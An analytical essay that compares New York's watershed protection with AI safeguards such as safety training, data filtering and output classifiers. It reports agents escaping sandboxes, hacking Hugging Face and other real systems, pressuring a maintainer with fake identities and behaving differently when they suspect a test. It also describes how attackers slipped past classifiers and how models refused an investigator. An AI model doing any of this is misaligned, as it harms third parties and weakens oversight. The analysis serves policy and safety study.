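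Monitoring that takes little compute can help investigators decide where to look. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) had Claude rate the safety of each conversation right after it answered. The rating takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation. On Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, 94% of the most serious ones, and 1% of harmless ones. A 1% false-alarm rate would be far too high for blocking people, but it is more tolerable for choosing which conversations to examine further. Since June, the method has uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods missed.

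Sometimes the developer leaves the filter off. Anthropic's biological weapons filters were not running for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months, according to *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026). Sharma and colleagues found a smaller fault of this kind in their own test, where an error let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. A filter that scores well in testing can still fail if the company connects it incorrectly.

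### The pause on general release

On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, disclosed that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. He wrote that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The quoted passage gives no figure for that standard, so outsiders can't tell from it how far short the classifiers fell, or whether they missed too much harm or blocked too many harmless requests.

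This is separate from the delay that Amodei announced in the same essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve its alignment and the security of its weights. Rojas (2026) notes in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company's current models stay available.

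The pause weakens the idea that a developer can always add a filter later. Anthropic had published two generations of classifiers and cut their running cost to almost nothing, but its models were ready before it had filters it considered good enough for them. It could wait because it had not released the models to the public. A developer that had already published the weights could not have waited. Anthropic does not appear to have resumed general releases by early December.

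## Whether one can replace the other, and which is cheaper

New York decided that a protected watershed could replace a filtration plant. Anthropic trains its models to refuse dangerous requests, but it still held back new models until it had better filters, so it evidently didn't think training could replace filtering. Whether upstream safety can replace output filtering depends on the kind of harm, and comparing their prices is useful only for harms where it can.

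### Substitutes and complements

Two safeguards are substitutes if having one makes the other less valuable, and complements if it makes the other more valuable. Under federal law, watershed protection and filtration were nearly perfect substitutes for New York while the city kept its waiver.

Safety training and an output filter are partial substitutes when an attacker has to get past both. Each stops some attempts, and the more often the model refuses, the fewer harmful answers the filter has to catch. A developer with very reliable safety training could therefore spend less on its filter.

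When an attacker can choose between two routes, the safeguards on those routes become complements. Someone who wants help with a dangerous virus can ask the model for what it learned in training, or paste in a scientific paper and ask about that. If 100 people are willing to try both, the developer stops none of them until it closes both routes, which stops all 100. It therefore gains little by adding one safeguard and waiting to see whether it needs the other.

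### Which safeguard covers which harm

| Kind of harm | Filtering the training data | Safety training before release | Output filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model recalls dangerous knowledge from memory | Works well if the data filter is accurate | Often works, but the knowledge stays in the weights | Stops most attempts |
| A user or a search tool supplies the knowledge | No effect | Partly works | Stops most attempts, because it can check the prompt as well as the answer |
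| Someone alters an open-weight copy | Works until someone retrains the model on the missing material | Easy to undo | No effect |
| The model misbehaves unprompted | Little effect | The main defence, but unreliable | Works only if it checks for that behaviour |

Data filtering has its best chance of replacing an output filter when the harm depends on facts the model would otherwise remember, though even there the evidence is incomplete. O'Brien and colleagues tested their models on four-option multiple-choice questions, excluding questions that other models could answer from the options alone. The unfiltered model got 43% right and the most strictly filtered one got 35%, while random guessing would give 25%. The same filtered model did no better than chance on the harder form of the test, so some of its 35% may come from clever guessing.

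A proper test of the first premise would compare a model trained on filtered data but given no output filter with an ordinary model that had one, and count how often each gave real help. O'Brien and colleagues measured quiz scores, while Cunningham and colleagues measured how often paid testers extracted detailed answers, so their results don't settle whether the premise is true.

Circuit breaking, the post-training method that O'Brien and colleagues tested alongside data filtering, helps when the user supplies the knowledge. It adds small sets of new weights at several points in the network and trains them so that harmless text produces the same activations as before, while harmful text produces unrelated ones. This disrupts the model's ability to use either a dangerous passage in the prompt or facts it remembers. Data filtering resists the retraining that undoes circuit breaking, but an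 attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the passage defeated the combination. The combination also held up better when the researchers put 16 sample questions and answers in the prompt to draw out the missing knowledge.

Both methods are upstream because the developer applies them before release. The result is good evidence that one upstream measure needs another, but not that either needs an output filter. For a closed model, an output filter that checks the prompt and answer together could do the same job as circuit breaking. The developer of an open-weight model can't rely on such a filter, so has more reason to use both upstream methods. O'Brien and colleagues think data filtering may be useful for closed models too, because classifiers are unlikely to stop every attack.

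### A model that misbehaves unprompted

Some harm doesn't begin with a malicious user. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) was testing whether AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, could solve a hacking challenge on a simulated network. The institute had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cybersecurity filters, as it often did to measure what a model could do. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how some agents took action against real people and organisations.

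UK AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models and found 19 actions that went beyond the test, across ten runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The other two came from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. UK AISI found no real-world harm, but judged that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided and that avoiding it had depended on human vigilance.

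Nobody had asked the model to deceive anyone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led it to believe it couldn't solve the challenge as intended, but it also misbehaved in runs where it had the instructions it needed. The institute hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because this hadn't seemed clearly necessary for models trained to behave well. The testers had, in effect, relied on the upstream safeguard, and it failed in about a fifth of Mythos 5's runs.

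This is strong evidence against relying on training alone for such a capable agent. It is weaker evidence for output filters, because the institute had turned the filters off and couldn't measure how many of the actions they would have blocked. A filter designed to catch malicious code might have stopped the submission but missed the fake identities.

### The break-even point

Where either safeguard would do, the third premise requires the upstream one to be cheaper. O'Brien and colleagues' figures allow a rough comparison of the computing costs. Let d be the cost of data filtering as a share of C, the computing used to train the model. Let v be the cost of an output filter as a share of I, the computing used to run the model over its lifetime. The two safeguards cost the same when:

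dC = vI, or I = (d/v)C

O'Brien and colleagues' most compute-intensive data filter used 0.83% as much computing as training the model. Anthropic's older classifiers added 23.7% to the computing needed to run a model, so they would match the filter's total once running the model had used 3.5% as much computing as training it. The newest design adds roughly 0.8%, so it would match the filter's total once running the model had used about as much computing as training it. Beyond these points, data filtering uses less computing than the classifiers.

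By O'Brien and colleagues' formulas, data filtering for one of their models would take as much computing as output filtering once the model had processed about 80 billion tokens with the older output filter, or 2.4 trillion with the newest. If a million people each used 10,000 tokens a day, data filtering would take less computing than the older filter after eight days. It would take less than the newest after about eight months, by which time the developer might already have replaced the model.

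Data filtering should take a smaller share of the computing for a larger model, though O'Brien and colleagues suggest only that the share may fall. By their figures, about 70% of the data filter's computing went into preparing it, mostly to have a language model write and label examples. The rest went into running the classifier over the training text. The computing needed to run the classifier grows with the amount of text, while the computing needed to train the model grows with the amount of text multiplied by the number of parameters.

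With ten times as much text and ten times as many parameters, training would take 100 times as much computing. The data filter would take less than four times as much, so its share would fall to about 0.03%. The share would probably be higher for a leading model, because its developer would want to filter out several dangerous subjects and might need a larger classifier. An output filter's share can also fall as models grow, because a classifier of the same size needs less computing relative to a bigger model.

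### What the sum leaves out

If the computing for training cost $100 million, 0.83% of that would be $830,000, and a small team of specialists could easily cost that much in a year. Both safeguards need people to write rules, check labels and test the results, so salaries may matter more than the cost of computing.

The sum also doesn't include what users lose. Data filtering may make a model worse at related subjects such as virology, and an output filter blocks some harmless requests. At the newest filter's refusal rate of 0.05%, a service that handled a billion requests a year would refuse 500,000 of them, though some of those refusals would be correct.

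Correcting mistakes could be the largest omitted cost, because fixing a data filter may mean retraining the whole model. Even a 1% chance of retraining has an expected cost of 1% of C, which is more than the data filter itself costs. The sum also omits safety training, but a developer would probably pay for that with either filter.

The choice was much clearer for New York, where a filtration plant would have cost almost ten times as much each year as the watershed programme, under the city budget office's 2009 assumptions. According to the AI figures, data filtering and the newest output filters each add less than 1% to the computing they apply to, and which one adds less in total depends on how heavily people use the model. The third premise therefore gives developers little reason to choose one over the other, and the added computing is a poor reason to leave out either.

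### Two barriers that fail together

Engineers often use several different safeguards so that harm occurs only if all of them fail, an approach called defence in depth. New York uses this approach even without a filtration plant. NYC DEP calls its method "multi-barrier" and disinfects the water however clean the source is.

Suppose that a model's safety training fails against 10% of attempted attacks and its output filter misses 5%. If the failures are independent, the share of attacks that get past both is:

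0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005

That is 50 attacks in every 10,000. In general, though, the second number has to be the share of attacks the filter misses among those that have fooled the model. If those attacks are also unusually hard for the filter, it might miss 40% of them. Then 400 in every 10,000 attacks (4%) get past both safeguards, eight times as many. The filter still misses only 5% of attacks overall, so a developer that tested each safeguard separately wouldn't notice the problem.

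In the worst case, every attack that the filter misses also fools the model. The filter then cuts successful attacks from 10% to 5%, whereas it would cut them to 0.5% if the filter and the model failed independently.

AI safeguards are likely to fail together. Attackers choose their methods, so once they find a way past each of two safeguards, they can use both methods in the same attempt. Cunningham and colleagues describe attacks that hid a request from the prompt classifier and, where necessary, disguised the answer from the output classifier. Developers can also give two safeguards the same blind spot by training them on similar examples.

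A data filter and an output filter should fail together less often than two classifiers on live traffic, because clever wording can't extract a fact that the model never learned. They could still share a weakness if the developer used the same list of known dangers for both. Data filtering could also make a probe less accurate, because the probe depends on the main model's activations, and the filtered model may be less able to tell dangerous biology from ordinary biology.

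Barriers are also weaker against people who can keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 0.5% chance of success, 200 attempts give a 63% chance that at least one succeeds. A developer can reduce this risk by suspending accounts that repeatedly set off the filter, but only if it controls access to the model.

### Portland's late filter

Like New York, Portland, Oregon, relied on a clean source, the Bull Run watershed, and did not filter its main water supply. The city lost its waiver after tests detected *Cryptosporidium*, a parasite that causes diarrhoea and is highly resistant to chlorine. It now has to filter the water, and is building a plant for a system that serves almost a million people.

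In February 2026 the Portland Water Bureau raised its estimate of the cost by $450 million, to $2.56 billion, and blamed permit delays. The previous estimate must therefore have been about $2.11 billion, close to the $2 billion Aggarwala used when he scaled Portland's costs up for New York. The new estimate is roughly $2,600 per person served.

A state appeals board upheld the project's land-use permits on 11 February, according to the Portland Water Bureau's *Strengthening our investment in safe, reliable water* (2026). More than 300 construction workers were on the project by then. The city is supposed to supply filtered water by September 2027 but has asked for another 24 months. That would extend the original ten-year wait to about 12 years, during which the city must take interim measures to protect public health.

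Only part of the $2.56 billion is the cost of losing the waiver. The Portland Water Bureau expects the project to also make the supply more reliable after earthquakes, landslides, wildfires and storms, which source protection alone could not do. New York may also be better prepared than Portland if it finds the same parasite, *Cryptosporidium*, because it already has an ultraviolet plant, and ultraviolet light disables the parasite.

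Portland's experience weakens the simple rule for deciding when source protection is cheaper, which assumed that a filter costs the same now or later. If U is the cost of the upstream measure, F the cost of the filter now, p the chance of needing it later and g the number of times more expensive it will be by then, protecting the source is cheaper on average when:

U < (1 − pg)F

In the earlier invented example, source protection cost 40, the filter cost 100, and there was a one-in-four chance of needing the filter later. If delay raised the filter's price by 21%, as in Portland's latest revision, the expected cost of protecting the source first would rise from 65 to about 70. Protecting the source first would remain cheaper than building the filter immediately until delay made the filter 2.4 times as expensive.

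A developer of a closed model can act much faster than Portland. Anthropic had a new classifier on Fable 5 within about three weeks. But that speed matters only relative to how quickly harm can happen, and the misconduct in UK AISI's test took place over four days. Developers can't add a filter to open-weight copies later at any price, so for those copies p matters far more than g.

### Checking the source

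Portland's tests found the parasite, which is the first thing the fifth premise requires. New York also monitors its water extensively. In 2025, NYC DEP ran 577,000 laboratory analyses covering about 350 properties and substances, on samples from 325 places in the watershed and 962 stations in the city. Instruments on buoys and streams took more than 3 million other measurements. The department also knows which results would put its waiver at risk, because the rules set numerical limits.

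AI developers can check even more items than that and still get a less clear answer. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models, with their cybersecurity filters off, gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real computer systems during tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

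Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts of its models' work. That search missed a set of transcripts containing the fourth case, which dated from January 2026 and wasn't found until August. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, more than 800 for every analysis New York made in 2025. A first scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million transcripts. Claude reviewed those and found the same four cases and no others as serious.

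That result is reassuring for one kind of incident, but a scan for internet access won't find a model that deceives users or deliberately does poor work without going online. NYC DEP has standard tests for known contaminants, while a developer also has to guess what kinds of misconduct to look for.

UK AISI had no system designed to monitor its agents as they worked. On 28 July, three days after the unsanctioned behaviour began, its general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test system, and the institute shut down all the runs within an hour. It has since begun adding checks that can flag or block an agent's actions as they happen, which is a form of output filtering for the tests.

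Bad behaviour can be hard to interpret even after a test has uncovered it. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated one such test in a simulation to find out why the model had acted as it did. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but gave invalid grounds. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people.

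UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) also found that telling the model its target was a real person unconnected with the test did not reduce the rate of attacks. Newer Claude models attacked less often but remarked more often that they were being tested, so the lower attack rate alone can't show whether they became safer or better at recognising tests. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model appears to think the situation is simulated.

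Outside reviewers have less evidence to examine than New York's regulator. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning aims or behaviour that their developer did not intend. One of the eight claims supporting this argument is that severe, pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" to have escaped notice. Reviewers have no agreed measurement, comparable to a bacteria count, for checking such a claim. Anthropic lists as one limitation that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

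The evaluation group METR reviewed that argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their work as relatively lightweight and based solely on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove parts of it, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. New York's regulator has more power than these reviewers because it can withdraw the city's filtration waiver.

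Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk was low as of July 2026. But they called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

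The reviewers agreed that the risk was low mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. They gave less weight to the company's safeguards and alignment training. A low-risk finding based on limited abilities may not last, because each new model is likely to be more capable than the one assessed.

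## Who pays and who is harmed

People often don't buy a safeguard, even a cheap and reliable one, when it would protect someone else. New York didn't have this problem with its drinking water, because the customers who pay for the water also drink it. NYC DEP runs the watershed programme and would also have built and run the filtration plant, and customers would have paid for either through their water bills. They would have overpaid or fallen ill if the city had chosen badly, and they have kept the money it saved by choosing well.

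The fourth premise, that whoever pays for the upstream measure keeps the saving, therefore held almost perfectly in New York City. The city didn't have to collect money from anyone else who would benefit.

### The towns upstream

The rules that kept the water clean restricted what people in the watershed could build, while most of the benefit went to people in New York City. Economists call this an externality, a cost that falls on people who are not party to the decision that caused it. The 1997 agreement shifted part of that cost to the city by requiring it to pay the towns.

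It is still unclear whether the city paid enough. *Community Vitality Study of the West of Hudson Watershed* (Rosenberg, Bishop and Little, 2025) compared towns inside the watershed with others nearby on measures ranging from housing to public health, and consulted more than 80 people. It could not determine whether the city's rules and programmes had left the towns better or worse off overall, because too many outside forces affect a rural town and it found no sensible way to combine the measures into one score.

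The watershed towns have a healthy environment and receive money that their neighbours don't, but they have little land left to build on and can't predict how long approvals will take. Even a two-month wait can make a project unfeasible for a seasonal business. People complained most about the cost of housing, which is also a problem outside the watershed.

The study is not fully independent, because the Catskill Watershed Corporation, which distributes the city's money upstate, commissioned it and chose the comparison towns. Payers also tend to measure their own costs more carefully than those they impose on others. The city has monitored its water intensively throughout the programme, but the study of the towns appeared 28 years after the agreement, and only because the state's health department required one.

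The Catskill towns got compensation partly because the city needed their cooperation to keep its filtration waiver. People whom an AI system might harm rarely have that kind of leverage over its developer, and most can't know in advance that they will be harmed.

### A measure worth buying that nobody buys

Suppose a model would cause $1 billion of harm on average, and a $200 million safety measure would halve it. The measure prevents $500 million of harm, so society's net gain is $300 million. But the developer bears only a tenth of the harm, through lawsuits, lost customers and repairs. The measure would save the developer only $50 million, leaving it $150 million worse off, so a developer that considers only its own finances wouldn't pay for it.

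In general, let H be the harm that a measure prevents, U its cost, and s the share of the harm that the developer bears. Society gains if H > U, but the developer gains only if:

sH > U

In the example, the measure would be worth its price to the developer only if the developer bore at least 40% of the harm. A developer that bore 10% would refuse to pay any price between $50 million and $500 million for this protection, although society would gain at any price in that range. For New York's drinking water, that share was close to 100%.

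The sum is the same whether the $200 million buys cleaner data, safety training or an output filter. An externality therefore weakens the private case for filters as much as the case for upstream work. What it favours is cheap measures over thorough ones, as a second invented measure shows:

| Measure | Cost | Harm prevented | Gain to society | Gain to a developer bearing a tenth of the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
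| Thorough | $200 million | $500 million | $300 million | −$150 million |
| Cheap | $20 million | $250 million | $230 million | $5 million |

If only one safety measure can be used, society should choose the more thorough one, but the developer will choose the cheaper one. The cheaper one could be a filter or an upstream measure, since neither clearly takes less computing.

The same problem affects how strictly a developer sets a filter it already has. In the earlier invented example, lowering the threshold stopped eight more harmful exchanges per million and blocked about 3,500 more harmless ones. Suppose each harmful exchange does $10,000 of damage and each false refusal wastes $10 worth of time. The stricter setting then prevents $80,000 of harm at a cost of $35,000, so it is better for society. But the developer bears only a tenth of the harm, or $8,000. It might bear half the cost of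 false refusals, or $17,500, because they annoy its own customers, so it would choose the looser setting.

### What could tilt the choice

Upstream safety work on an open-weight model helps everyone who downloads it, but the developer can't charge them for it. The developer of a closed model can recover some of the cost of both training and filters from its customers. The open-weight developer therefore has less financial reason to pay for upstream safety, even though it can't rely on filters instead.

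If a closed model causes harm, its developer can fix or withdraw it, and has some reason to do so while the harm is damaging its business. Copies of an open-weight model may still be in use years after its developer has stopped earning anything from it. Safety work before release is therefore more valuable to society when the model is open-weight, but the developer gains little more by doing it.

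Safeguards against misuse are worth less when rivals are careless. If people switch to a rival's model and three fifths of the harm that the $200 million measure would have prevented happens anyway, the measure prevents only $200 million of harm and society breaks even. The developer's own reason to pay may weaken less, since it could still avoid blame for harm that a rival's model caused.

A rival's carelessness doesn't make a careful developer's agents any more likely to misbehave, for example by attacking someone. So competition weakens the case for filtering out dangerous knowledge or blocking dangerous requests more than the case for training a model to behave well. But it also makes any safety work that delays a release more expensive.

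A developer's share of the harm can also be small because it can't lose more than it owns. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a disaster costing $100 billion, and the developer has assets of $10 billion. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the developer's expected loss is only a tenth of that, $100 million, even if the law makes it pay for everything. Halving the chance of the disaster would cut the developer's expected loss by $50 million. Halving the damage would benefit society just as much but save the developer nothing, because $50 billion would still bankrupt it. The developer therefore has little financial reason to pay for monitoring that would stop a disaster partway through.

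### Who pays when several firms share a model

A company that builds a product on somebody else's model has its own reputation to protect, so it may pay for safety that the model's provider neglects. Tsoy analysed this mathematically in October 2026, using a market with one provider and several competing firms. Events happen in a fixed order:

1. The provider decides how much to spend on the model's safety.
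2. Each firm bargains with the provider over the fee for using the model.
3. Each firm decides how much to spend on further safety training for its own version.
4. The firms compete by choosing how much to produce.

Using the model makes production cheaper but causes accidents, such as bad advice, that cost the firms money. A firm's cost for each unit it sells is:

c = a + b/(k + n^ρ)^β

Here n is the amount of safety data the provider has trained on, and k is the amount the firm adds. The exponent ρ is between 0 and 1 because the provider's general data is less useful for the firm's particular task. The number a is the cost that would remain with perfect training, b determines the cost of too little training, and β determines how quickly more data reduces that cost.

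Each firm has a target level of safety and adds to the provider's work until it reaches that target. When the provider does more, the firm adds less, but total safety never falls.

The firms generally aim for more safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take sales from its rivals. It counts those sales as a gain, but for the industry they are partly a transfer between firms. Tsoy's formulas imply that with five firms selling moderately similar products (0.5 on a scale from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical), a change in one firm's accident costs affects its own profit 2.3 times as much as it affects the industry's. This doesn't mean that the firms spend too much on safety, because industry profit leaves out the harm to everyone else.

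The provider has the opposite problem, because it spends before it negotiates the fees. Suppose $60 million of safety work would be worth $10 million to each of ten firms. The work is worth doing, because the firms would gain $100 million in total. But if the provider has half the bargaining power, its fees rise by only $50 million and it loses $10 million. The firms would willingly pay more as a group, but they negotiate separately.

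With twenty such firms, the provider would collect $100 million, enough to cover the cost of the work. A provider has more reason to make its AI model safe when more firms depend on it. In Tsoy's economic model, a provider with enough customers may do so much safety work that the customers add none of their own. If those firms compete fiercely, the provider may even spend more on safety than would maximise industry profit. Flat subscription fees also encourage it to spend more than per-token fees do.

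An open-weight alternative would give the firms more bargaining power over fees, but in Tsoy's analysis it doesn't change how much the provider spends on safety. A firm that switches to the open model generally has a less safe product, because it no longer benefits from the provider's safety work.

Tsoy's model covers only lower-impact errors, which become steadily rarer as developers train on more safety data, and excludes catastrophes. The only spending it includes is on training, so it can't show whether a provider would prefer training to output filters. It counts only harm that costs somebody in the market money. An extension adds harm to consumers, but neither version includes harm to people who never bought the product. The model therefore gives good reason to expect a travel agency to fix a chatbot that embarrasses it, but very little reason to expect anyone to pay to protect people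 who aren't customers.

### When a weak rule makes a product less safe

When an AI provider and its customers divide the safety work, a weak safety standard for the downstream firm alone can make the final product less safe than no standard at all, according to *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025).

Their simplest model has one provider and one firm, which agree how to split the revenue before either does any safety work. The provider first makes the AI model safe to some level, and the firm can then make it safer. Revenue grows with the safety of the final product, and each party's costs grow with the square of the improvement it makes. The table applies their formulas, in arbitrary units, to a case in which the two have equal costs and split the revenue evenly.

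| Rule | Safety when the provider has finished | Safety of the final product | Provider's profit | Firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Firm must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Provider must reach 0.5 and firm must reach 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Without a rule, the firm adds 0.25 to whatever safety the provider has contributed, so if the provider does less, the product is less safe and earns both of them less. A rule requiring the firm to reach 0.49 removes the provider's incentive to contribute. The provider can do nothing, knowing that the firm will meet the standard alone and still make a tiny profit. In this example, any standard between 0.375 and 0.5 makes the product less safe.

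The last row shows the opposite effect. Standards for both parties double the product's safety and raise both parties' profits. Each would have been willing to do more if it could trust the other to do the same, and the standards give it a reason for that trust.

Tsoy doesn't find that weak rules backfire, and attributes the difference from Laufer and colleagues' result to their model's simpler costs and lack of direct competition and bargaining. The firms in the two models also respond differently to the provider. In Tsoy's model, they top up safety to a target. The provider already knows they will make up for some of what it leaves undone, so a standard below that target changes nothing. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the firm adds a fixed amount, so the standard gives the provider a new guarantee. Which response is more realistic probably varies by industry, and neither result is strong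 evidence about any actual law.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI's testing harmed Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets and had no say in OpenAI's decisions. OpenAI was testing several models on a set of hacking problems called ExploitGym, in a sandbox meant to be cut off from the wider internet. The models got out through a previously unknown flaw in software made by JFrog. Between 9 and 13 July they attacked Hugging Face, apparently to do better on the test. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, reports that OpenAI also confirmed break-ins to four accounts on four publicly available services.

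The damage could have been much worse. Most of the roughly 17,600 actions failed, and according to a Hugging Face employee, the agent ran every destructive cloud command only as a simulation. The company found no tampering with its public models and datasets.

But Hugging Face had to clean up after a test that someone else had chosen to run. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how staff rebuilt the affected machines, replaced stolen credentials and brought in outside specialists. The company also advised users to replace their access tokens, which passed some of the work on to them. The disclosure gives no cost for any of this work.

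Hugging Face also seems to have discovered the attack before OpenAI knew about it. It disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. On 21 July OpenAI, which could have prevented the harm, revealed that the agents were its own. According to a Reuters report that Forlini cites, it had realised this only after Hugging Face's disclosure. New York, by contrast, tests its own water, and its customers would complain if the tests missed something.

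The agents were taking part in an internal test, so OpenAI's customers weren't the ones exposed. In Tsoy's account, pressure for safety comes mainly from firms that pay more for a model that causes them fewer accidents, and that pressure would have been weak at that point. Safety training or a more secure sandbox might have prevented the attack, but an output filter on the public product could not have.

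Other developers' filters then made the investigation harder. Hugging Face gave the attack logs to commercial models for analysis, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. According to Forlini, the models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines.

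These false refusals delayed Hugging Face when it had the least time to spare, but had little effect on Anthropic. In the invented example about thresholds, the developer feels false refusals more than missed harm, but a filter can also seriously harm people who have no influence over how strict it is. The switch to GLM-5.2 also shows how easily a skilled user can get around a filter by choosing another model. Hugging Face had a good reason to switch, but an attacker could do the same.

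### California's suit

California is trying to make OpenAI bear more of the cost. On 16 November 2026 the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company over the break-in. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports Bonta's claim that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without necessary safeguards, and that the resulting danger makes the company a "public nuisance" under state law. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones.

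The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). If it was, OpenAI could have weighed the risk to outsiders before it ran the test. In its complaint, the state also alleges that OpenAI officials told Bonta's office they had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and that the company then refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). No court has ruled on these allegations.

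OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. It said that since the incident it had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for spotting agents that depart from their instructions. If the problem is common to the whole industry, the economic argument is stronger, because other developers have the same weak incentives to protect outsiders.

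Other states share this concern. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* quotes Sunday's warning that the consequences of inadequate safeguards "can extend far beyond the companies developing them".

A successful suit would raise the share of the harm that OpenAI bears, but it might not do much to raise the share a developer expects to bear when deciding whether to pay for a safeguard. That expected share also depends on the chance that somebody will trace the harm to the developer, sue and win. If the developer expects to pay for half the harm whenever that happens, but puts the chance at one in five, its expected share is a tenth. Tracing was possible here partly because Hugging Face had detailed logs and OpenAI came forward, but somebody who loses money to a scam may never learn which model wrote the messages.

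Giving up profits also might not compensate the victims. The amount would depend on what OpenAI had gained, which could be far more or far less than what Hugging Face and its users lost.

### Why developers pay anyway

If developers cared only about harm that directly cost them money, they would probably do much less about safety than they do. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated plans for managing the risks of advanced AI in 2025, when most such measures were still voluntary. They also point out that misuse and malfunctions can erode trust and slow the adoption of AI, which gives developers a commercial reason to prevent them. But a plan costs much less than a safeguard, so the number of plans is weak evidence of how much companies will spend.

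Delaying a product costs more, so Anthropic's decision in November to postpone pretraining its next model by at least six weeks is better evidence that a developer will give up something valuable for safety. If a new model would earn $2 billion a year and its successor still arrived on schedule, losing six weeks of sales would cost about $230 million. That is more than the price of the measure that the developer in the first example refused to buy.

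Besides the safety reasons it gave, Anthropic may have considered its reputation, customers who prefer a careful supplier, or skilled staff who could leave for a company they trust more. OpenAI had similar reasons to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra in September after the model did badly in safety tests. Each of these pressures means a developer loses something when its model causes harm it doesn't directly pay for, so its effective share of the harm may be well above what a court would make it pay.

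The two cases don't show that the share is large enough. Anthropic kept selling its existing models during the delay, and OpenAI's tests had found problems that its customers would have noticed. Reputation probably works best for faults like these, which users can see and blame on a particular company. It works less well for harm to strangers or harm that nobody can trace.

If a serious accident makes the public distrust AI in general, careful developers lose customers along with the careless one, so even the damage to trust is partly an externality. A developer that waits six weeks bears the full cost of the delay, while its rivals share any trust it earns for the industry and can use the time to catch up.

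Anthropic's spending doesn't favour one kind of safeguard either. The training delay and the pause on general releases meant it was paying for upstream safety and output filtering at the same time. The cost of both depended partly on what its rivals did while it waited.

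## Rules that would make developers bear the cost

A law can make every developer pay for safety at once, so a careful one loses less ground to its rivals. New York's saving depended on a law like this. The second premise is that the payer would have to buy the filter without the upstream measure, and this was true for the city only because a federal rule would have forced it to build the plant. The premise mostly fails for AI because US federal law doesn't require developers to put output filters on language models, so a developer that cleans its data avoids no compulsory expense.

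### A duty to filter, with a way out

The water rule requires cities to filter their water, but exempts a city for as long as it can prove that its source is clean. A supply that causes an outbreak of waterborne disease can't qualify. New York's December 1993 exemption came with more than 150 conditions, according to the Watershed Agricultural Council's *Filtration Avoidance and the Catskill/Delaware System*.

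A similar rule for AI might require an output filter for each dangerous subject, such as biological weapons. It would exempt a model that, without a filter, gave no more dangerous help than an ordinary model gives with one.

| Part of the water rule | Counterpart for AI | Could a regulator check it now? |
|---|---|---|
| Default duty to filter | A filter that stops a set share of test attacks | Yes, for known kinds of attack |
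| Limits on bacteria and cloudiness | A limit on how often the unfiltered model gives dangerous help | Only in narrow tests |
| Control of the land | Records of the training data and control over copies of the model | Records, if the developer kept them; control of copies only for closed models |
| Continuous sampling | Monitoring of live use and reports of incidents | Partly, and only where the developer runs the model |
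| Renewal every five to ten years | A fresh decision for each new model | Yes, but within weeks or months |
| A plant design kept ready | A tested classifier, switched off | Yes |

The savings from a waiver encourage upstream work only if the filter is expensive. New York's waiver saved the city far more than its watershed programme cost. Suppose the computing to run a popular closed AI model costs $1 billion a year. The newest classifiers add roughly 0.8%, so a waiver would save the developer about $8 million, which wouldn't pay for much upstream work. The developer might still want the waiver so that it could stop refusing honest biologists.

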